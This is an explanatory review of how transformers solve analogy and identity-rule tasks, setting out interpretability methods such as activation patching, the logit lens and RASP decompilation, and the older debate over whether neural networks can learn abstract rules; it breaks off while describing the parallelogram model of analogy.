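# How transformers solve analogy tasks: recovering the learned algorithm, and what it shows about abstract rules

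## What is an analogy task, and what would count as solving it by an abstract rule?

An analogy task gives a relation in one case and asks for the item that completes the same relation in another, as in "glove is to hand as sock is to what?" In *Analogy*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gentner (2025) calls two sets of things analogous when the members of each are related to one another in the same way, whether or not the things are alike.

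Psychologists devised these tasks for people. In the 2020s researchers began giving them to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems they tried. Those scores don't show how the model solved the problems. Nobody writes the procedure that a neural network follows. It results from training, which adjusts a great many numerical weights until the outputs are right. Some researchers therefore study the internal computations of trained networks and try to write the procedure down step by step. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models. It bears on a question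 much older than transformers, which is whether a neural network can learn a rule that holds for any items, or only a very large store of associations among the items in its training data.

### Four kinds of task

The most familiar kind of analogy task uses pairs of words. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, give the example "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the relation is "author of" and the answer is George Orwell. Word pairs require knowledge of the world as well as reasoning, because a solver that doesn't know Orwell's name can't give the answer, however good it is at analogies.

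Letter-string puzzles require much less knowledge. The cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell introduced them to test computer models of analogy. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl becomes ijkm, because the rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The puzzles get harder when the second string is arranged differently from the first, such as with doubled letters (iijjkkll) or in reverse order (lkji). The solver then has to work out which part of it corresponds to the last letter of the first string before changing anything.

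Problems based on identity rules require no knowledge about the items. A and B are placeholders, and the rule specifies only which items are the same. "Cup tree cup" follows the rule ABA, and "cup tree tree" follows ABB. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built each problem from two complete examples and an unfinished third. They drew the items at random from the vocabulary and never repeated an item across examples. After "cup tree cup" and "blue nine blue", the sequence "fork moon" should continue with "fork". If the examples had followed ABB, the right continuation would be "moon".

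The remaining kind maps the items of one domain onto the items of another. The stock example compares the atom to the solar system, and Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, used it to set out what became a leading psychological theory of analogy. On this theory people represent a domain as objects, attributes of single objects (the sun is yellow) and relations between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). To interpret the analogy they pair the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, discard the attributes, and carry the relations across with the new objects substituted:

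REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) → REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)

An analogy carries over only some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass is part of the analogy between the solar system and the atom. Gentner explains this by proposing that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The physics of central forces links mass, attraction, distance and revolution, so changing one changes the others, but temperature plays no part in that system.

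Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built a miniature version for a small transformer. They invented a set of entities, put a randomly chosen relation label on each ordered pair, and copied the whole pattern of labels onto a second set of entities. Some training facts state a relation within one set. Others pair an entity with its counterpart in the other set, by way of a special symbol, f. The researchers keep some of these counterpart pairs out of training, and the model has to work them out from the relations alone. (They illustrate the idea by pairing the sun with the proton, where Gentner has the nucleus. In ordinary hydrogen the two are the same thing.)

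### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned for that token during training. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at that token's position in the text. Each layer of the model in turn reads the residual stream at every position and adds a vector to it.

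Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. From the vector *x* at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying *x* by three learned matrices: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For position *i*, the head compares its query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

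weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output(*i*) = Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) · *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, while the values are the information it passes along. The head can therefore use one property to find a match and pass along another. For example, it could match positions because they hold the same word but pass along only the match's position in the sequence. This separation will be important for identity rules.

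Each layer usually also has a feed-forward part, often called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

A transformer can use two attention heads to help predict "cup" after the prompt "red cup red cup red", where each word is one token. In an early layer, one head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about which word is there. Both "cup" positions now encode their own word and the fact that "red" came before it. In a later layer, another head forms a query at the final "red" that matches keys for "preceded by red". Both "cup" positions match, so they get most of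 the attention weight. Their values carry the word "cup", which the head adds to the residual stream at the final position, raising the logit for "cup". Researchers call the later head an induction head. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field that studies such internals, uses the induction head to illustrate what it means to explain a prediction by its mechanism.

This mechanism copies literal words, so it cannot follow an identity rule. After "cup tree cup", "blue nine blue" and "fork moon", the last word, "moon", has not occurred before, so there is no earlier successor to copy. A model that answers "fork" must be using a different mechanism, one that treats "cup", "blue" and "fork" as filling the same role.

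### Recall, likeness and rule

A model can answer an analogy correctly by recalling a stored pair. Given "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", it may produce "George Orwell" from the last few words alone, because the title and the name occur together so often in print. To screen for this, Lee and colleagues removed every analogy that a model could still solve after they deleted "Jane Austen", or the whole first pair, from the prompt. They also removed analogies where the model could not complete plain statements such as "The author of 1984 is", because a wrong answer to the analogy might then come from missing knowledge rather than bad reasoning. The screening is sensible, but it removes only direct recall of the answer. A model might still do well because the new question resembles other questions about authors in its training text.

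Judging by likeness to training cases is harder to detect than recall, because it also extends to new cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguishes it from rule-following with an example in Marcus (2001), *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*. A learner sees four inputs, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an identical output. Asked what 1111 gives, people say 1111. But the last digit was 0 in every training output, so 1110 fits the data just as well, and some networks produce it. People don't always follow rules either. Marcus describes an experiment in which subjects pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The subjects corrected their aim most strongly near those locations and less and less further away, as one would expect if they were judging by likeness.

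A rule, in Marcus's sense, is a relation between variables. The rule behind his example is *f*(*x*) = *x*, and it works the same for any *x*, familiar or not. A look-up table of any length is not a rule in this sense. Marcus chose identity because each new input requires a new output, so the answer cannot be retrieved from memory. Gentner makes the related point that "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

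Recall, likeness and rule give the same answer on most ordinary test items, so a high score on those items doesn't show which one a model used. Researchers have to construct items where the answers differ. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, did this for identity rules. In some of their training sets, certain words appeared only in the A role and others only in the B role. When this was true of the whole vocabulary, a model could identify the rule from the third word of a solved example (an A-type word meant ABA) without comparing words. At test time they swapped the roles, so that a learned association between words and roles would lead to the wrong answer and a rule about sameness would still lead to the right one.

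There is a limit to how new a test item can be. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) points out that people who learn a rule about identical items apply it to items they have never seen, while many learning algorithms may not. Depending on how an algorithm encodes its inputs, training may give it no way to tell apart two items that were both absent from the training data. A transformer has a version of this problem, since training never shapes the embedding of an absent token to mean anything. The experiments described here test familiar tokens in new combinations or roles. Minegishi and colleagues, for instance, withhold a pair of counterparts, but both entities appear in other training facts. This is a fair test of a rule, but a weaker one than Marcus's ideal of extension to any item.

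### Three things "abstract" can mean

Researchers who say that a model has learned an abstract rule may mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One criterion for an abstract rule is that it does not depend on the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues tested for this with pairs of prompts in which the same word fills the A role in one and the B role in the other. If a component represents the role, its output should change when the same word switches roles and stay the same when the words change but the role does not.

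Another criterion is that the rule does not depend on the prompt's format. The relation "opposite of" can appear in a list of pairs (hot: cold, tall: short), in a plain question, in a multiple-choice problem or in French. A person would say that the relation is the same each time, but a model may represent it differently, and experiments that use only one format cannot show whether it does.

Another test of an abstract rule is whether it transfers to new domains. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 letter-string puzzles in which the second string consisted of words, such as "cold cool warm", so it had to translate a step along the alphabet into a step along a temperature scale. GPT-3 did well on these, though its performance varied by type of change. Other researchers dispute how robust its success on letter strings was.

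A mechanism could have one of these properties and lack the rest. A procedure for ABA might accept any word in the vocabulary but fail when the examples have four words instead of three. A model might represent "capital of" identically in every format but not use that representation outside geography. The task built by Minegishi and colleagues tests mapping between domains, but its default version has only 20 entities, each with its own trained embedding, so success on it is little evidence that a model can handle arbitrary tokens. Gentner's 1983 paper treats abstractness as a matter of degree. As the objects in the familiar domain become more like variables, "the atom is like the solar system" gradually becomes "the atom is a central force system".

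### The dispute over symbols

Since the 1980s, cognitive scientists have argued over whether neural networks can have rules of this kind. Connectionists hold that networks of simple units joined by adjustable connections can explain thinking. Their opponents hold that thinking needs symbolic representations, which have parts, and processes that respond to how those parts fit together.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the classic attack on connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by switching on three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. If it also represents the belief that Bill hates Sally, six features are on. The same six would be on if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary, so the features don't show whom John loves. Finer features, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary, would fix this, but the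 network would then need about as many features as there are sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn's solution is to build complex representations from reusable parts, as a symbol system does. They grant that a network could run such a system, but argue that the network would then be only the hardware, and the theory of thought would still be a theory of symbols.

*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) poses a dilemma for connectionism. Thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. (Gentner uses "systematicity" differently, to mean the preference for connected relations.) If connectionism cannot explain the systematicity of thought, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it explains it by implementing a symbol system, it offers no alternative to one.

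Some connectionists responded by designing networks whose activity represents which item fills which role, showing that networks can have key properties of symbol systems. Others disputed the supposed evidence for rules. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already built a network in 1986 to explain how children might learn the English past tense without anything like an explicit rule.

Marcus's opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, divides symbol manipulation into three separable hypotheses. The one that matters for analogy tasks is that the mind represents abstract relationships between variables. Marcus is known as a critic of neural networks, but he accepts that they can represent such relationships. A network that devotes a single unit to a variable can compute *f*(*x*) = *x* for every number using one connection of weight 1, and with certain caveats it must generalise. A network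 that spreads a variable over many units can represent the same rule but doesn't have to. When it does, Marcus says, it implements the rule rather than eliminating it.

The best-known evidence that people have such rules early in life comes from a 1999 study by Marcus and three colleagues. They reported that seven-month-olds who had listened for two minutes to syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", could tell that pattern from another when both used new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern, by 40% on average. They argued that simple neural networks could not do the same. Several groups of connectionists soon published networks that they said reproduced the finding. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) surveys the models on both sides.

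The finding now looks doubtful. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 20 earlier reports and found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, closely repeated one of the original experiments with 96 infants and found no sign of rule learning. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then analysed 650 infants from 30 laboratories, using new syllables recorded to suit many languages. They found no difference in looking time between familiar and unfamiliar patterns, and their margin of error allows a difference of at most about 3%. Different stimuli might explain some of the gap between the original and later results, but the 2022 study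 used the original stimuli. These results don't affect the logic of the ABA task, which adults solve easily and which still rules out recall of stored pairs, but they do weaken the claim that human infants are born with the ability that networks were supposed to lack.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers can in principle run symbolic programs. It introduces a language for writing these programs, general enough to express any computation, and a compiler that turns them into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler sets the weights, every step of the resulting network can be inspected. Smolensky and colleagues note that this shows what a transformer can compute, not what one learns from data.

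## How is an algorithm read out of a trained transformer?

Unlike a compiler that sets a transformer's weights, training leaves no record of what each weight is for, so researchers infer the procedure from the numbers the model computes. They usually start by designing prompts that differ in one respect. Then they look for the layer where the answer appears and the components that produce it, work out what those components represent, write down a procedure and test it. Some of their tools show only that a piece of information is present inside the model, while others show that the output depends on it, which is a stronger finding and usually takes more work.

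### Choosing the prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the choice of prompts affects which components a researcher can find. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a researcher compares this prompt with "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs, so any difference inside the model must be related to the landmark. Comparing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead finds the components that represent the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the ones that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A comparison can't reveal components that behave the same way in both prompts, so the one with the Louvre misses those that represent "this sentence is about a location", however important they are.

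For identity rules, the researcher has to separate the rule from the words. Yang and colleagues did this with two kinds of prompt pair. Here they are with the words used earlier:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ABA) | cup tree cup, blue nine blue | fork moon | fork |
| Contrast that isolates the rule (ABB) | tree cup cup, nine blue blue | moon fork | fork |
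| Contrast that isolates the token (ABA) | cup tree cup, blue nine blue | moon fork | moon |

The base prompt and the ABB prompt contain the same words and have the same right answer. Suppose a researcher copies an internal value from the ABB prompt into the model's run on the base prompt. If that value encodes the rule, the model should apply ABB to "fork moon" and answer "moon", which is wrong for both prompts. If the value encodes the answer "fork", copying it doesn't change the model's answer.

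The third prompt reverses the test by keeping the base prompt's rule and swapping its last two words. Copying a value that encodes the next word itself should now change the answer to "moon", but copying one that encodes "the first word of this example comes next" has no effect, because that value is the same in both prompts. If copying a component's value changes the answer with one pair of prompts and not the other, we can tell which kind of information the component carries.

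### Finding where the answer appears

The quickest way to look inside is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. A transformer normally converts only its last residual stream vector into logits. The logit lens does the same to the vector *h* from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last:

logits = *W* · Norm(*h*)

*W* is the model's own output matrix, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer. The lens also works at positions other than the last. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that the top-scoring tokens at the end of the name "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". *From Early Encoding to Late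 Suppression* (2026) used the lens on character-counting problems to find where a model suppresses a correct answer that it had computed earlier.

In training, the output matrix decodes only final-layer vectors, so the logit lens can misread vectors from earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens's failure at middle layers well documented, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) used only the last ten layers for this reason. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens also systematically favours some vocabulary items. The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a learned adjustment, different for each layer, before decoding the vector. Even a perfect readout would not show that the model uses what the lens finds, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs its logit-lens readings with experiments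 that change the vectors.

The lens has another weakness for identity rules. It can show the layer at which "fork" starts to score higher than "moon", but it can't show the model computing the rule "the first word of the example comes next", because the vocabulary has no token for that rule.

A linear probe can test for any property that a researcher can label. The researcher collects residual stream vectors *h* from many prompts, labels each one ABA or ABB, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for ABA and negative for ABB. If the probe classifies new prompts correctly, the vectors contain information about the rule. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes three problems with probes: one that is too simple may miss information, one that is too complex may learn spurious patterns, and the model may not use the information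 even if the probe detects it correctly.

*Patchscopes* (2024) uses a model to decode vectors into text. The researcher copies a vector from a run on one prompt into a run on a second prompt, which is written so that the model's continuation will express what the vector encodes. The position, layer and model can differ between the two runs. The method needs no labels and is more flexible than the logit lens, which *Patchscopes* treats as a special case. But the continuation also depends on the second prompt's wording and on what the model can express in text, so it's better treated as a clue to what the vector encodes than as a measurement.

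### Finding the components that matter

Attention patterns are easy to inspect, since the model computes a weight for every pair of positions, and they can suggest a hypothesis about what a head does. A head that detects which words match, for instance, should attend from the third word of an example to the first under ABA, and to the second under ABB. But the weights don't show what information the head passes along or whether later layers use it.

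Attention knockout tests whether attention between two positions matters by blocking it. The researcher sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. Geva and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") over several middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the effect coming from earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject.

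Knockout can miss indirect routes. If an early layer has already copied the subject to another position, the last position can still get it from there, and the blocked route will look unimportant.

Activation patching is the main tool for finding components. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the other prompt and replaces one value with its saved counterpart. The value can be the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one layer, or the output of a single attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces and narrowing down.

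The causal mediation score measures the result. Call the model's usual answer to the prompt the original answer, and call the answer that the hypothesis predicts after patching the predicted answer. The score is the predicted answer's logit minus the original answer's logit in the patched run, minus the same difference in the unpatched run:

*s* = (*P*′ − *O*′) − (*P* − *O*)

*O* and *P* are the logits of the original and predicted answers before patching, and *O*′ and *P*′ are their logits afterwards. Take some invented numbers for the base prompt. Before patching, "fork" (the original answer) has a logit of 8 and "moon" (the predicted answer) has 5. After patching, "fork" has 6 and "moon" has 7. The score is

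(7 − 6) − (5 − 8) = 1 − (−3) = 4

and the model now answers "moon". The score measures how far the patch moved the model, not whether the answer changed. If patching had left "fork" at 7 and "moon" at 6, the score would be (6 − 7) − (5 − 8) = 2, a real effect, but the model would still answer "fork". Subtracting the unpatched difference removes any preference that the model already had between the two words.

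Yang and colleagues computed this score for each layer and position of Llama3-70B, a large model from Meta, and then for each attention head. They averaged it over 20 randomly chosen prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the scores describe only how the model gets these problems right.

With ABA and ABB, both prompts in a pair have a right answer. Many experiments instead pair a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted one, which doesn't. Patching corrupted values into the clean run (noising) shows which components the behaviour needs, while patching clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) shows which are enough to restore it.

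Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with three imaginary components, where A and B feed into C and C produces the output. If C needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, because B is still intact, but denoising either one restores it. So patching in only one direction can miss most of a circuit.

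In real models, when researchers disable an important head, a backup head that was doing little may take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so disabling the main head would have shown only about 30% of its contribution.

Denoising can also make a late component look more important than it is. The component's clean value already contains the results of all the clean steps before it, so patching in that value may restore the answer by itself even though the component depends on many others. Path patching, a finer version of the method, changes only the connection between two components, which shows whether one affects the other directly or through a third.

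*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared ways of corrupting a prompt and of measuring the effect, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that different choices could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Ablation needs no second prompt. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks whether performance drops. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score text, warns that zero ablation always puts a model in a state outside its normal range. Performance may then drop because later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Yang and colleagues ablated heads with high causal mediation scores. To guard against this kind of error, they also ran a control in which they instead ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer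 as each of those heads.

The set of heads that matter for a task may not be unique. Nam and colleagues gave every attention head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained the gates while leaving the model's weights alone, once with a pressure to keep heads and once with a pressure to remove them. A head whose gate stays open even under pressure to remove it seems necessary for the task. They repeated this ten times on syntax problems for each of four Llama 3 models. In each model, fewer than 2% of heads seemed necessary every time, but 68% to 73% seemed necessary at least once. Each model apparently contains many small sets of heads that can do the task, of which a published circuit may be just one, and a head's role appears to depend on which others are active.

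Nam and colleagues also compared their gates with causal mediation. Heads with high causal mediation scores generally had high gate values, but the gates identified many other heads too. In their view, causal mediation rarely flags an irrelevant head but misses many relevant ones, and it requires a hypothesis and prompt pairs written to match it.

### Finding what the components represent

Patching shows that a head's output matters for the rule, but it doesn't show what that output, a list of numbers, represents. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, measures which inputs produce similar outputs.

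The third word of the first example is "cup" in both the base prompt and the ABB prompt, but it matches the first word under ABA and the second under ABB. The researcher records a head's output at that position in both prompts, does the same with many other sets of words, and calculates how similar every pair of outputs is. If the head represents the role, its output for "cup" under ABA should be closer to its output for "lamp" under ABA than to its output for "cup" under ABB. If it represents the word, the two outputs for "cup" should be closer. Yang and colleagues did this with 40 sets of words, each arranged in four prompts. They found that the outputs of some heads depended mostly on the role but also slightly on the word.

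The analysis can only distinguish hypotheses that predict different similarities. In these prompts, "matches the first word of the example" and "matches the word two places back" are true in exactly the same cases, so similarity scores cannot distinguish them. Like a probe, the analysis also does not show whether later layers use the information.

Researchers can also read the weights without running any prompts. For a head in the first layer, they multiply its query and key matrices by the embeddings of all the tokens. This produces a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, where each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another. If the head matches identical tokens, the large entries lie on the diagonal. A similar multiplication with the value matrix shows which output tokens the head promotes for each input. Geva and colleagues found that heads that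 retrieve facts often store pairs of subjects and attributes in their weights in this form.

This method covers every token, including those the researcher didn't think to test. But it gets much harder to apply after the first layer, where heads work on mixtures of everything earlier heads and MLPs have added to the residual stream.

### Writing the procedure down

Once researchers know which components matter and what they seem to represent, they can propose a procedure that the model follows and test it as a whole. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing prompts that vary everything the procedure refers to, noising every component outside the proposed circuit, and checking that the model still gives the same answers. If it does, the circuit contains enough components to produce those answers. But it may also contain unnecessary ones, and the description of each part may still be wrong.

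A circuit is also an awkward way to express an algorithm, because it is a diagram of components and connections, usually for prompts of one length and layout. Suppose a model copies a list by finding where the current word occurred earlier. For a list of ten words, the diagram must include connections from every position where that word might be, and a list of eleven adds another position. In code, one line could describe the same step for lists of any length.

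Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a programming language for this purpose, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Each operation corresponds to something a transformer can do:

- **select** compares a key at each position with a query at each position and marks the pairs that meet a condition. It corresponds to computing attention weights.
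- **aggregate** averages the values at the marked positions. It corresponds to the output of an attention head.
- **element-wise operations** transform the value at each position separately, as an MLP does.

Every program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (called indices, counting from 0). This one reverses its input:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
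reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Given "hey", position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, so the output is "yeh". The induction head described earlier also takes two lines:

```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line stores the previous token at each position. The second line finds the positions whose stored token equals the current token and returns the tokens at those positions. At the end of "red cup red cup red", it returns "cup".

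RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the information at those two positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that short RASP programs define functions that are easy for a transformer to represent. It also conjectures that if a short program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones.

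To see whether trained transformers use such programs, Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with the attention patterns of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the agreement varied and was only partial for reversal. The closest match was on a counting task, where a two-layer model reached 99.9% accuracy, but they had trained that model to reproduce the program's attention patterns as well as the right outputs.

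Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, tried to get readable programs by restricting the transformer. Each head in their models reads named variables and follows a discrete rule, so a trained model converts directly into Python code. The code can be long; their best program for reversal had 1,893 lines, or 713 after simplification. The restrictions also made training harder. In one test on reversal, models trained from random weights got only about 24% of tokens right, although they could represent a solution the researchers knew. When the researchers set by hand which variables each attention head reads and which positions it matches, and trained the rest, all three runs got about 95% right.

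### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. They use a dialect of RASP whose select operation gives graded weights, as real attention does.

The first step is to rewrite the whole model as a program, with a separate variable for every route that information about tokens and positions can take through the network. A single first-layer head already needs four select lines, because its queries and keys can each use the token or the position. The rewriting is exact if the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors between components, can be replaced with fixed linear operations. But the number of lines grows very quickly with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer model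 gave 56 lines and a four-layer model gave 16,201,616.

They then remove the lines that make almost no difference to the model's predictions and, where they can, replace learned matrices with simple named operations such as "key equals query". Both models trained to find the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three-line program, which averages all the tokens to get the proportion of each symbol, uses the proportions as logits, and applies the softmax. For copying a list without repeats, the method recovered the induction head program by itself. For sorting numbers, the recovered program attends to numbers larger than the current one, gives the most weight to the smallest of them, and outputs that number.

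Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as a success if the program matched the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of test inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens but compared program and model on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they chose the model that performed best on longer inputs. They recovered a program for all eight algorithmic tasks where that model handled the longer inputs, but for none of the other three: binary addition, copying strings with many repeats, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

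Huang and colleagues also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Models handled longer strings in 14 of them, and the researchers recovered programs for 9 of those 14. They recovered none for the other three. The failures don't follow difficulty in any simple way. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep, but failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep because that model depended on its normalisation steps in a way that no linear operation could imitate.

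Picking the best model for each task makes the method look more reliable than it is. When they trained ten models with the same design on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point, they recovered programs from 56 of the 80:

| Task | Programs recovered (out of 10 models) | Models that handled longer inputs (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
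| More frequent of two bits | 10 | 10 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 10 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copy a list with no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copy a list with no repeated pair of neighbours | 7 | 10 |
| Reverse a list with no repeated token | 9 | 8 |

The two columns mostly agree, which supports the idea that models handle longer inputs when they have learned a short program. But two of the interleaved-string models yielded programs without handling longer inputs, and at least three of the models that copied lists with no repeated pairs handled longer inputs without yielding a program. Models trained on the same task also didn't always learn the same kind of program. The seven programs for copying lists with no repeated token were of three kinds.

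A failed extraction is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that can't handle longer inputs probably has no short program, but they admit that the method can miss one that exists. Their models are all small, and each does one task. They doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, though parts of one might be.

### Programs for the attention heads of language models

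In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) explain attention heads in real language models, but only one head at a time. They record a head's attention weights on short children's stories and give a summary to another language model, which writes a Python function to predict the weights from the text alone. The function is corrected once, based on the sentences where it did best and worst. Finally, they test every function on every head and keep the best match for each head.

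They score a match by dividing the overlap between the real and predicted weights by their combined extent:

IoU = Σ min(*A*, *Â*) / Σ max(*A*, *Â*)

*A* is a real attention weight, *Â* is the predicted one, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. IoU stands for intersection over union, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller weights for each word sum to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

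The best programs had an average score of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 for Llama-3B, according to the main text. An appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. The programs fitted BERT much less well. BERT is an older model whose heads attend to later words as well as earlier ones. For over 95% of heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program had been written for a different head. Many of these programs therefore describe behavior common to multiple attention heads.

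A good match doesn't show that a program can do what the head does in the model, so Hayes and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. When they used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss.

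Comparing the programs with ablation, which deletes heads instead of replacing them, gives weaker support for the programs. Many heads attend mainly to the first token of the text and contribute little, so a simple program can match them and the model can do without them. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs gave no better perplexity than deleting them. On the benchmarks, the two methods gave nearly the same results until they were applied to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The best evidence for the programs is that in GPT-2 and Llama-3B they raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. But a program replaces only a head's attention weights. The values that the head passes along still come from the trained model, and the program doesn't explain them.

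## What algorithm does a small transformer learn when it is trained on analogies?

Minegishi and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on their two matched sets of entities, then looked for the procedure it uses to find a counterpart that they had kept out of training. They conclude that the model adds two vectors, one for the source entity and one for the special symbol f, which means "the counterpart of":

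target ≈ source + f

Unlike the RASP programs described earlier, which mostly find matching tokens and copy them, this procedure has no matching step. It adds the same f to every source, which can work only if training has arranged the vectors of the second set of entities like those of the first.

### The parallelogram

The idea is about fifty years old. In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by moving through a mental space in which similar things lie close together. They used a three-dimensional map of mammals, built from people's judgements of how alike the animals are. To answer "A is to B as C is to what?", their model takes the step from A to B and repeats it starting from C:

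D = C + (B − A)

The four points form a parallelogram. There is rarely an animal exactly at D, so the model predicts that people will prefer the available answer nearest to D. People's rankings fitted this prediction well.

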